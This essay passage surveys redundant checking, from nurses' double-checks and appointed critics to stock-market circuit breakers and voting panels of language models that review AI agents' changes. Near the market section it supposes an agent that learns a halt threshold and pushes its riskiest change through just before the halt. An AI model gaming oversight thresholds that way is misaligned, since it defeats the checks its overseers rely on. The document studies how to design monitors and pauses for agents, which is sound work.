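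Nurses have understandable reasons for not always checking as required. The review of their adherence lists frequent interruptions, high workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a feeling that the check is unnecessary. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers defeat safety measures, for example by propping open locked doors with waste baskets, because they care most about getting the work done. A manager who responds to skipped checks by demanding more checks may only make this worse.

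The results outside hospitals look no better at first. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine quantitative studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and laboratory tasks such as proofreading, and none showed that two people detected errors better than one. Nine studies of mostly fair quality are weak evidence for either keeping or abandoning such a common practice.

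### Pairs who know about each other

Laboratory experiments can show what happens to the second person's contribution. Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, has run a series of them. In the one conducted with Jahn and Manzey, 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. While doing two other jobs, they watched an automatic controller and could verify each of its 144 decisions by opening two readings. Some worked alone. Others believed that a partner was watching the same controller and that the experimenters would evaluate only the team's result.

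People working alone fully verified 112 decisions on average, and people with a partner verified 85. Together, two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If both had kept up the solo rate and skipped decisions at random, they would have covered about 137. The controller never made a mistake, so the experiment measured effort and not how many errors people caught.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) also measured errors. People with a partner found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. But the effect disappeared among those who expected feedback on their own performance after the session. They worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. This is encouraging because telling people that their own work will be visible costs much less than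 hiring a third checker.

Pairs also do better than individuals when one person works after the other, at least in some tasks. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched blurred images for the letter E among similar-looking Fs, a stand-in for reading mammograms. A tenth of the images contained a target. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, about 3 per session against 1.6 for individuals, though both numbers were low.

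In a second experiment, the inspectors who went second did see marks, which Cymek had scripted to look like the work of an excellent colleague. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the people who went first. They also raised far fewer false alarms than people working alone, perhaps because they saw less need to add anything. The marks stopped in the last quarter of the session, as if the colleague had become tired. The pairs still found 67% of the targets then, almost twice the share found by people working alone.

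Like the pairs in the chemical plant, these pairs knew that only their joint result counted, but they showed no clear loafing. The most likely explanation is workload. The image inspectors had one job, while the plant operators had three and could use the time they saved. This fits an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, in which people with several jobs cut back sharply on checking when they could see a reliable predecessor's decisions, but not when those decisions were hidden. Even in that experiment, the pairs found more defects than people working alone.

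Of these experiments, *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) comes closest to a person checking an AI agent. In it, 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some of them worked after a robot "colleague" that had supposedly inspected the boards, though the researchers had prepared its marks in advance. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, and half of the images would have been enough to show the students that it was excellent. It then missed five defects. Students who worked without the robot's marks found 4.2 of those five on average, and students who worked after the robot found 3.3.

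The students with the robot uncovered as much of each board as the others, spent as long on it and said they had tried just as hard. They seem to have looked at the defects without taking them in, much like the nurses in the resuscitation exercise. A company would not detect this problem by logging how long its reviewers spend on each change.

The size of the effect depends on the measure. The share of the robot's mistakes that got past the second check rose from about 15% to 34%, so the checker's *m* more than doubled. But the robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects itself. If the students left those marks in place, each team found about 98% of all defects, compared with roughly 80% for a person alone. A second checker who checks less carefully can therefore still be worth having, but it would be a mistake to estimate the team's reliability from how well people check alone.

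### Appointed critics

A second checker often sees the same work and agrees with it. Some organizations therefore appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, tested whether an appointed critic has the same effect as someone who really disagrees.

Nemeth describes the experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018). Each participant had to decide how much compensation to award in a case, and saw arguments attributed to other group members but written beforehand by the researchers. Two of these members shared the participant's preference for a low award. The third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high award. When B argued for a high award, some participants learned that B sincerely held this view and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's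 arguments were word for word the same. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated the participant's own thoughts from those that repeated someone else's.

The appointed critic mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent encouraged them to think in other directions. Since the arguments didn't differ, the reason must lie in what people believed about the person making them. It may have been that nobody knew what the appointed critic really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of appointed critic: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to believe the assigned position and one known to reject it. The study also measured the number and quality of solutions people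 proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three appointed critics.

Oddly, critics who are assigned a position lose force even when they believe it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that nobody can really argue with someone who is playing a role. A group can't change the mind of someone who is pretending, and it has little reason to fear that the pretender is right. Nemeth also says that a majority draws its power from unanimity, so one real challenger frees the others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

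These experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, and more thoughts don't guarantee a better decision. There is also no correct answer to look up for how much to award. If an appointed critic points out that the dose on a syringe is ten times the prescribed one, the critic doesn't need to be sincere, because the other nurse can read the label. Sincerity probably matters most when the objection is a matter of judgment.

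Appointed critics look better in research on decision quality. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectic inquiry, in which one side presents a plan and the other presents a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to produce them. Every group used one of these two forms of staged dissent, so the experiment doesn't show whether either is better than ordinary discussion. Taken with Nemeth's results, it suggests that an appointed critic can improve a plan but is a weak substitute for a colleague who thinks the plan is wrong.

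### What a second checker needs

A second checker needs separate information, because agreement among people who look at the same data can be worthless. On 9 November 1979, screens at four US command centres showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack because an exercise tape running on the computer system was feeding all four. NORAD ended the alarm within six minutes because it could check with a radar station and satellites, neither of which had detected a missile. In 1961, the crew of a bomber flying near Thule radioed the radar station there and reported that there had been no attack.

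Hiding the first checker's answer is an easier way to keep two judgments independent, but the evidence for it is mixed. It prevented loafing in the plant experiments, but the pairs who searched for letters did about equally well whether or not the second checker could see the first one's marks. Hiding the answer makes most sense when the second checker is busy and the first is reliable. Agents can also defer to one another, but a company can easily withhold one agent's verdict from the next.

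Personal responsibility also matters for busy checkers. When two nurses check the same thing, each takes only half the responsibility. Feedback on the errors each nurse missed makes the second check a separate responsibility, but someone has to find those errors, which is difficult when real ones are rare. Airport security deals with this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, so that screeners see threats more often.

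The checker also needs a real chance of being heeded. Two Thiokol engineers, Boisjoly and Thompson, raised the problem with the seals the night before *Challenger* flew. They were sincere, knew the booster, and were right. But they didn't have the data that the launch rules required, and the managers voted unanimously to go ahead. The engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, whereas a sailor on a carrier can stop a landing without such proof.

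## Forced pauses in automated trading

People can't check orders as fast as they arrive in a stock market, where computers place most orders and can react to a price within thousandths of a second. Exchanges and regulators therefore use rules that delay trading. Some halt trading when prices move too far, and others slow or group orders throughout the day. Because exchanges record every order and its time, these rules are probably the best-documented attempts to slow down fast machines.

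### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US shares and futures, traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large companies. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, within 20 minutes according to WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*. The program ignored the price and aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, so it sold faster when the market was busier.

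High-frequency traders, firms whose computers often hold a position for only seconds, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth with each other. In 14 seconds near the end of the fall, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell more, even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors who wanted to get out sold about 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while investors who wanted to get in bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales.

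The E-mini lost more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard at CME, its exchange, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and the price rose to 1097 in the next three minutes, according to Senate testimony by CME's chairman, Duffy (2010).

### What five seconds could do

CME built the safeguard to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. In ordinary trading, a sell order immediately takes the best available offer to buy, so when buyers are scarce the price can drop through one level after another before new buyers respond. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through (IFM, 2011), so offers to buy had time to accumulate.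 The pause lasted five seconds, which is long enough for a computer to submit a new order but too short for a person to work out what is happening.

CME Group (2010) gives the same explanation, though the exchange has an interest in its safeguard looking good. The pause came exactly at the day's low, but this is weak evidence that it worked, because the safeguard trips when a fall is at its most extreme, and some falls would reverse at that point anyway. Stronger support for CME's explanation is that the program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. The recovery therefore can't have happened because the program stopped selling, and it's more likely that buyers had come back.

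As the E-mini began to recover, a second, worse crisis hit individual shares on the stock exchanges, where some briefly traded for a penny. The regulators also blamed this partly on pauses. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. When they stopped, buyers disappeared while sell orders kept arriving. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

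CME's pause that afternoon probably helped, but many of the firms' own pauses did harm. CME paused trading for buyers and sellers alike and let them keep submitting orders, whereas each firm paused only its own trading. An agent organization could repeat the firms' mistake by suspending its reviewer agents after an alarm while its coding agents keep releasing changes.

### Market-wide circuit breakers

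A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts trading once prices move past a threshold. The US adopted a market-wide version after the 1987 crash, and it now tracks the S&P 500. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges stop for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., because a halt just before the close would leave people no time to trade afterwards.

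The market-wide halt rule did not stop trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 because its lowest threshold was then a 10% fall. According to the stock exchange IEX (2020), the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better, and regulators then lowered the thresholds. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, called for "deep breath mechanisms" in a statement on the preliminary findings. The SEC also approved halts for single shares within weeks of the crash. In the first version, a share that moved 10% within five minutes stopped trading for five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

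The market-wide circuit breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, after tripping only once before, in October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The coronavirus was spreading and investors were selling heavily. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes after the index fell 7%, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that returns stabilized on average after the halts and that selling pressure eased. The trading firm Optiver, in *Market-wide circuit breakers*, also thinks the halts worked well, but it complains that the coordinated rules don't apply before the market opens.

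These are interested parties, and so were many members of the official Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, which consisted of exchange representatives advised by people from large investment and trading firms. It is also unclear what would count as success. On 16 March the index hit the threshold for a halt moments after opening and still closed 12% down. If the economy really is in trouble, share prices should fall, and a halt can at best make the fall more orderly.

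### Rushing to sell before the halt

China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016, and the regulator suspended it on the evening of 7 January, after four trading days. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market until the next day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market shut for the day after about a quarter of an hour of actual trading.

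Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a halt makes people trade sooner, which brings the halt on. If the index is down 4.5%, someone who needs to raise cash today risks being locked in by waiting, so it makes sense to sell now. If enough people reason this way, the index soon reaches the 5% threshold. The Chinese thresholds made matters worse because they were so close together. When trading resumed after the first halt, everyone knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day.

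It is hard to say how much of the fall this explains. China's currency was weakening that week, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shares also kept falling later in January, without the rule. In the United States, the WFE found the opposite pattern, with traders tending to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. But three of those four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush. Four halts are too few to settle the matter, and the wide gap between the American thresholds may have prevented a rush.

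The effect could matter for AI agents too, because it requires only that participants know the threshold and stand to lose from the halt. If an agent has a deadline and is told that its team will stop at the tenth failed test of the day, it has a reason to push its riskiest change through after the ninth failure.

### Shorter delays and the race for speed

IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. The delay helps protect investors from trades at stale prices. Suppose buyers on other exchanges are offering $10.00 for a share and sellers are asking $10.02, and an investor has left an order with IEX to sell at the midpoint, $10.01. Prices elsewhere then jump to $10.04 and $10.06. Without the delay, a trader with a very fast connection could buy at $10.01 on IEX before the exchange registered the jump, then sell elsewhere at $10.04.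 The coil delays that trader's order but not the prices IEX receives from other exchanges, so IEX has moved the investor's price to $10.05 by the time the order arrives.

IEX's delay can be very short because it only has to give a computer time to update one number. Price updates must be exempt from the delay, because slowing them equally would leave the fast trader just as far ahead. Ordinary orders at a fixed price get much less protection, because IEX doesn't reprice them and the investor's instruction to cancel is delayed too.

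In their 2015 paper *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that the race for speed is a symptom of bad market design, and they propose changing the market itself. Exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so when news breaks, a trader who is first by a nanosecond can trade against every out-of-date price. The firm that posted such a price tries to cancel it, but many others are trying to trade on it, and one of them usually gets there first. The firm covers these losses by offering worse prices to everyone.

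Each firm therefore has to spend on speed or lose to those that do. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private cable that cost $300 million. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) measured price gaps between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. The two should move together, and when one lags, a fast trader can profit from the gap. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit per gap hardly changed, so firms had paid to capture about the same profit sooner.

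One proposed remedy for the race to trade fastest is to collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. Being one millisecond faster then helps only if the news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, which happens 1% of the time. Otherwise all the firms see the news before the auction, and those that want to trade on it must outbid one another. In his slides, Budish (2016) describes this as competition moving from speed to price. An investor waits at most a tenth of a second, which no human would notice.

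In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and his co-authors add that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because firms that no longer fear being beaten by faster traders would offer to trade larger amounts. This prediction seems plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence of a wasteful race for speed. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had long matched orders in batches, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. An exchange that slows down alone may also lose business to faster ones, unless a rule requires them all to slow down.

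### Circuit breakers for AI agents

AI agents that buy, sell and bargain for people could start a similar race. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants haggle ever faster to get their users the best deal. They write that real-time human oversight will often be impossible, so the guardrails have to be in place beforehand. Batching might suit this problem well, since an agent would gain little by making a thousand offers a second if the seller considered offers once a minute.

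*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a later paper by the same group, proposes circuit breakers for a market of agents. Monitors watch for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of the resources. In response, the system might first charge particular agents more per transaction or limit their requests, and in the worst case it would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The paper also proposes hiding the details of the monitoring from the agents, which might weaken any magnet effect, although agents could still learn a threshold by triggering it.

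Financial authorities are considering measures that include circuit breakers or kill switches to halt trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Seers, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the idea in a June 2026 speech called *Agents of change*. The Bank is also working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate what makes agents herd, according to Computer Weekly.

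The most detailed test so far is a simulation by Wang and Saxena (2026) in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They first showed three language models a holding of 300 shares and a fake headline about an investigation into the company. Two of the models sold every time and the third sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding. They then put hundreds of simple agents that copied this behavior into an artificial market. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, about as long as a popular trading design takes to reach one. With 400 agents, the headline alone made the price fall by nearly 10%.

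The researchers added to their simulation the pause that US exchanges now use for shares in large companies. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. In a second scenario, a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents that had the most crash-prone habits. The pause started twice per run in this scenario, but the price still fell 12.9%.

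A different pause worked much better. A fixed rule, which didn't wait for a language model, froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after any unusually sharp fall within a minute. This cut the headline crash to 1.1% and removed everything the agents had added to the outside crash. However, it also caused false alarms, from none to 2.4 per calm hour depending on the model. None of the 15 published trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes such a halt.

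Not all automatic rules were safe, however. When each agent had a stop-loss that sold its shares at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits, the kind of cascade that CME's safeguard is meant to prevent. A limit that only stopped the agent from trading didn't have this effect.

Timing also matters. When the simulated agents decided at varied intervals, between one and ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in 13% of headline runs instead of all of them, though 600 still did so in 97%. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary software. A hundred processes lost their AI provider and all switched to a backup that accepted only a few requests a minute. Rejected processes waited exactly two seconds and retried together, so the backup never recovered. The solution was to make each process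 wait longer after every failure, plus a random amount of time. If a company pauses all its agents for the same ten minutes, they may likewise all come back at once.

### Pausing without understanding

CME's five-second pause helped even though nobody understood the flash crash by the time it ended. Regulators took almost five months to publish their account, and in 2015 US authorities added a new suspect, a trader in London who had placed huge sell orders that day with no intention of filling them.

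The pause could help because many participants already had a rough idea of what the shares were worth. They could see that the price looked too low without knowing why it had fallen. Wang and Saxena's simulation also includes such traders. In its main experiments, the share is worth exactly $100, and a group of traders who know this buy whenever the price is lower. The freeze stops the agents while these traders continue. If most of the buyers were AI agents, the freeze could remove them too, as the firms' own pauses removed buyers in 2010.

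According to FOW, an advisory committee to the US regulators thought that the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but could be too short if major news broke, because people would need time to work out a new price. The market-wide breaker's 15-minute pause gives them some of that time. Tomašev and colleagues go furthest by tying the restart to a diagnosis of the anomaly, so nobody has to guess the right length of pause in advance. But whoever has to classify the anomaly while the business is at a standstill will be under great pressure to call it harmless.

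Most agent organizations have nothing like a share price that outsiders can correct during a pause. If twenty coding agents are spreading a faulty change through a company's software, a ten-minute pause won't bring in outsiders to fix it. The pause does keep the damage from growing, and a person may use the time to restore an earlier version, even without knowing what went wrong. If nobody does, the agents resume with the same instructions and the same faulty code.

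## Panels of language models that vote

A company can add checkers for its agents without hiring people by sending each proposed change to several language models, asking each one to approve or reject it, and counting the votes. The models answer within seconds. Unlike models in a discussion, they never see one another's answers, so one model's mistake can't influence the others' votes. The company has to decide how many approvals to require, and it needs to know how much a second model adds if it tends to go wrong on the same cases as the first.

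### All must approve, or one is enough

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared organizations that require different numbers of approvals and whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, everyone must approve a project. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when nine investors turn a founder down and the tenth provides the money.

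A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects, because each one has to get past every reviewer, but it also rejects many good ones. A polyarchy requires only one approval, so it rejects fewer good projects but accepts more bad ones. The three reviewers with vetoes in the earlier example, who each missed 20% of errors, formed a hierarchy. As a polyarchy, they would stop just 0.1% of harmless actions but miss 49% of errors, more than twice as many as a single reviewer.

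Either rule can be sensible. An agent that wants to delete a database should probably need every reviewer's approval. When agents sort customer complaints, one vote should be enough to prompt a closer look, since ignoring a real fault usually does more harm than reading a false report. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees that require more than one approval but not unanimity, and to the cost of each extra evaluation. But the theory assumes that members err independently.

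### Separate programs, shared faults

Engineers made the same assumption when they developed N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310's wing flaps used a two-program variant that disconnected the system if the programs disagreed.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, under instructions not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions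 failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight of the 27 failed at once.

A shared education doesn't seem to explain this, because the common faults the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were probably harder for everyone. For example, the program had to recognize when three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is then 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently.

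In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents worked from the original specification and produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. The most common fault was again geometrical. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs in all three languages, and from several companies' agents, made this mistake.

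Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs, but it couldn't help when two of the three had made the circle mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and found a smaller benefit from voting. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a company would most want a second opinion. The weaker result with a single model fits a suggestion by Hadfield and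 Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, that AI errors may be more correlated than human ones because companies copy the same agent.

### Why extra voters stop helping

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine Sah and Stiglitz's theory with correlated errors. In their basic model, whether a voter gets a case right depends on a factor common to the whole panel, such as a sentence that every model tends to misread, and a factor particular to that voter. The correlation ρ (rho) is the share of the variation that comes from the common factor. At ρ = 0 the voters err independently, and as ρ approaches 1 they behave like a single voter.

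If two voters are each right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time if they were independent.

Adding voters averages out the individual parts but leaves the common part untouched. In an infinitely large panel only the common part remains, and the majority is wrong whenever that part alone is bad enough to outweigh the voters' ability. If each voter is right with probability *p*, this happens with probability

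Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For *p* = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0.84. Dividing by √0.6, or 0.77, gives 1.09, and 13.9% of a bell curve lies more than 1.09 standard deviations below its middle. So the majority vote of infinitely many voters with ρ = 0.6 is wrong about 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5.8% for five independent voters.

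The first few added voters bring most of the benefit. With ρ = 0.6, a single voter errs 20% of the time, a majority of three errs 17% and a majority of five errs 16%, so five voters provide about two-thirds of the improvement possible with majority voting. The number of approvals required makes a bigger difference than the number of voters. The table shows what the model implies for five voters who each judge good and bad proposals correctly 80% of the time.

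| Approvals required | Bad accepted, ρ = 0 | Good rejected, ρ = 0 | Bad accepted, ρ = 0.6 | Good rejected, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03% | 67% | 3.6% | 45% |
| Four | 0.7% | 26% | 8.7% | 27% |
| Three | 5.8% | 5.8% | 16% | 16% |
| One | 67% | 0.03% | 45% | 3.6% |

Correlated errors weaken each rule where it is supposed to be strong. A panel in which all five reviewers must approve lets through 3.6% of bad proposals, more than a hundred times as many as it would if the reviewers erred independently. That is still far fewer than the 20% that a single reviewer would let through.

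### How strongly 28 models agree in error

To measure ρ, Li and Hai had 28 language models judge 1,557 items with known answers. The models checked whether evidence supported a claim, whether a worked solution to a maths problem was correct, whether a program contained a planted bug, and whether an answer was true or a popular misconception. Each model judged each item four times, which gave 174,384 votes. Twenty of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the other eight were commercial, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

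Asking the same model again barely helped. The typical correlation between repeated samples was close to 1, and a majority vote of three samples lowered the loss, a combined measure of both kinds of error, by only 0.001. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, with most pairs between 0.24 and 0.85. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many voters would be wrong 4% of the time at the low end of that range and 18% at the high end.

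After adjusting for how capable the models were, Li and Hai found no clear difference between how many mistakes models from the same family share and how many models from different families share. Choosing a critic from a different provider may still help, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic will make different errors.

In a comparison of panels of three models with panels of 25, the larger panels had 21% less loss in checking facts, 13% less in reviewing code and 11% less in spotting misconceptions, but needed about eight times as many calls. They did slightly worse in mathematics, probably because many of the smaller models were close to guessing, and adding more models that guess doesn't make a panel accurate.

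These numbers have limits, partly because the models had to answer with one word and the commercial ones had their step-by-step reasoning switched off. When Li and Hai repeated the votes with reasoning, the estimated correlations among open-weight models fell in all four tasks, though the fall in mathematics could be due to chance. The commercial models showed no clear change. Without reasoning, their correlations were high, at 0.90 for facts and 0.78 for misconceptions. But these figures come from three and ten pairs of models, respectively, and joint failures are hard to measure in good models because they seldom fail.

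### Choosing the threshold

Majority voting treats both kinds of mistake alike, which is rarely what a company wants. Li and Hai summarize the costs in one number, κ (kappa):

κ = (share of bad proposals × harm of accepting one) / (share of good proposals × harm of rejecting one)

The loss of a voting rule is the share of good changes it rejects plus κ times the share of bad ones it accepts. Suppose accepting a bad change does fifty times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the weight Turan gave to the worst misses, and five independent voters are each right 80% of the time. If 1% of changes are bad, κ is about 0.5 and a simple majority is best. If 10% are bad, κ is about 5.6 and the company should require four approvals. With ρ = 0.6, it should require all five.

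Li and Hai chose thresholds using half of their items and tested them on the other half, over a range of values of κ. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 (lower is better). Choosing the threshold by cost, while still assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. The total improvement was 15.7%, and more than four-fifths of it came from choosing the threshold by cost.

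A company that has never measured a correlation can still get most of the benefit by estimating how often its agents propose something bad and how serious each mistake would be. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, but in many of those cases both thresholds must have worked about equally well. No threshold helps much if the voters are near-copies. For panels made of one model's repeated answers, the total improvement was about 2%.

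### When unanimous approval is a warning

A proposal with more approvals is normally more likely to be good. Li and Hai prove that this can stop being true if the voters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

Suppose that nine models review code, and each independently approves 75% of good changes. Exactly eight will approve a good change about 23% of the time, and all nine will about 7.5% of the time. Suppose also that 10% of bad changes contain a kind of fault that none of the models can detect, so all nine approve them. On other bad changes, the models err rarely and independently. Eight approvals are then almost proof that a change is good, because bad changes get either nine approvals or only a few. Nine approvals are more likely for a bad change, at about 10%, than for a good one, at about 7.5%.

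In this example, the ninth vote to approve removes most of the reassurance that the first eight gave. This isn't a reason to reject every unanimous approval, because if 1% of all changes are bad, a unanimous vote raises the chance that a change is bad to only about 1.3%.

The effect may be small for a typical panel. In Li and Hai's data, the average correlation across open-weight families was 0.60 on bad items and 0.58 on good ones. But some pairs of models that checked facts or misconceptions were noticeably more correlated on the bad items. A company that already plants known errors to test its reviewers can also count how many of those errors pass without any objection.

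### The Six Sigma Agent

In manufacturing, "six sigma" means at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) claims to reach this standard with agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. The system, developed at the company Lyzr, splits a task into small steps and gives each step to five agents, preferably based on different models. It groups the answers by meaning and takes the largest group. If the vote is too close, it adds more agents, up to thirteen. The paper claims that the system is 14,700 times more reliable than a single agent.

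The arithmetic assumes that the agents fail independently. Patel and colleagues state this assumption first, and they write in their appendix that the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which gives the chance that a majority fails under that assumption. They therefore calculated the figure of 3.4 per million rather than counting observed errors. The calculation also seems to be wrong, since the formula gives about 1.0 per million for thirteen agents. The researchers don't report how many steps they tested, and confirming such a low rate would take millions of steps.

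The procedure would also miss its target on yes-or-no decisions, even if every error were independent. By default, the system accepts a 4–1 vote without adding agents, and five agents, each with a 5% error rate, would choose the wrong answer by 4–1 or 5–0 about 30 times per million decisions.

Patel and colleagues do consider correlation, and they offer a formula for it:

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × (error rate of one agent)

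The paper reports a correlation (ρ) of about 0.08 for agents from different model families. At that value, the second term of its formula alone is 0.08 × 5%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the target. Because of an algebra mistake, the paper nevertheless states that eleven agents could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. Its formula implies that thirteen agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.00005, and that eleven would miss the target even with no correlation.

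A fall from 50,000 errors per million to 4,000 would still be a twelvefold improvement, and many companies would pay for it. Li and Hai's measurements suggest a smaller improvement. With their ρ of 0.6, a panel of voters who are each wrong 5% of the time would still make about 17,000 errors per million, however many vote. Patel and colleagues measure ρ on a different scale, where Li and Hai's 0.6 would be about 0.27, more than three times the value Patel and colleagues report. The tasks were different, so neither figure establishes what a given company would see. Patel and colleagues accept that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

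### Which second opinions are worth buying

Repeated answers from one model are the least worthwhile votes to add to a panel. They are easy to set up, but they mostly reproduce the first answer. Reasoning may make them somewhat more useful. In a small check with five models, the correlation between repeated samples fell from about 1 to 0.8 when the models reasoned first, but that was still twice the correlation between different models on the same task.

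A second and third model are usually worth paying for, because they cost little and bring a large part of the available gain. The company should test candidates on its own past cases and choose models that fail on different items. After about five voters, money is probably better spent on a more accurate reviewer or a different kind of check, such as running the code. In the example with ρ = 0.6, a single model that is right 87% of the time beats a majority vote of any number of models that are each right 80% of the time.

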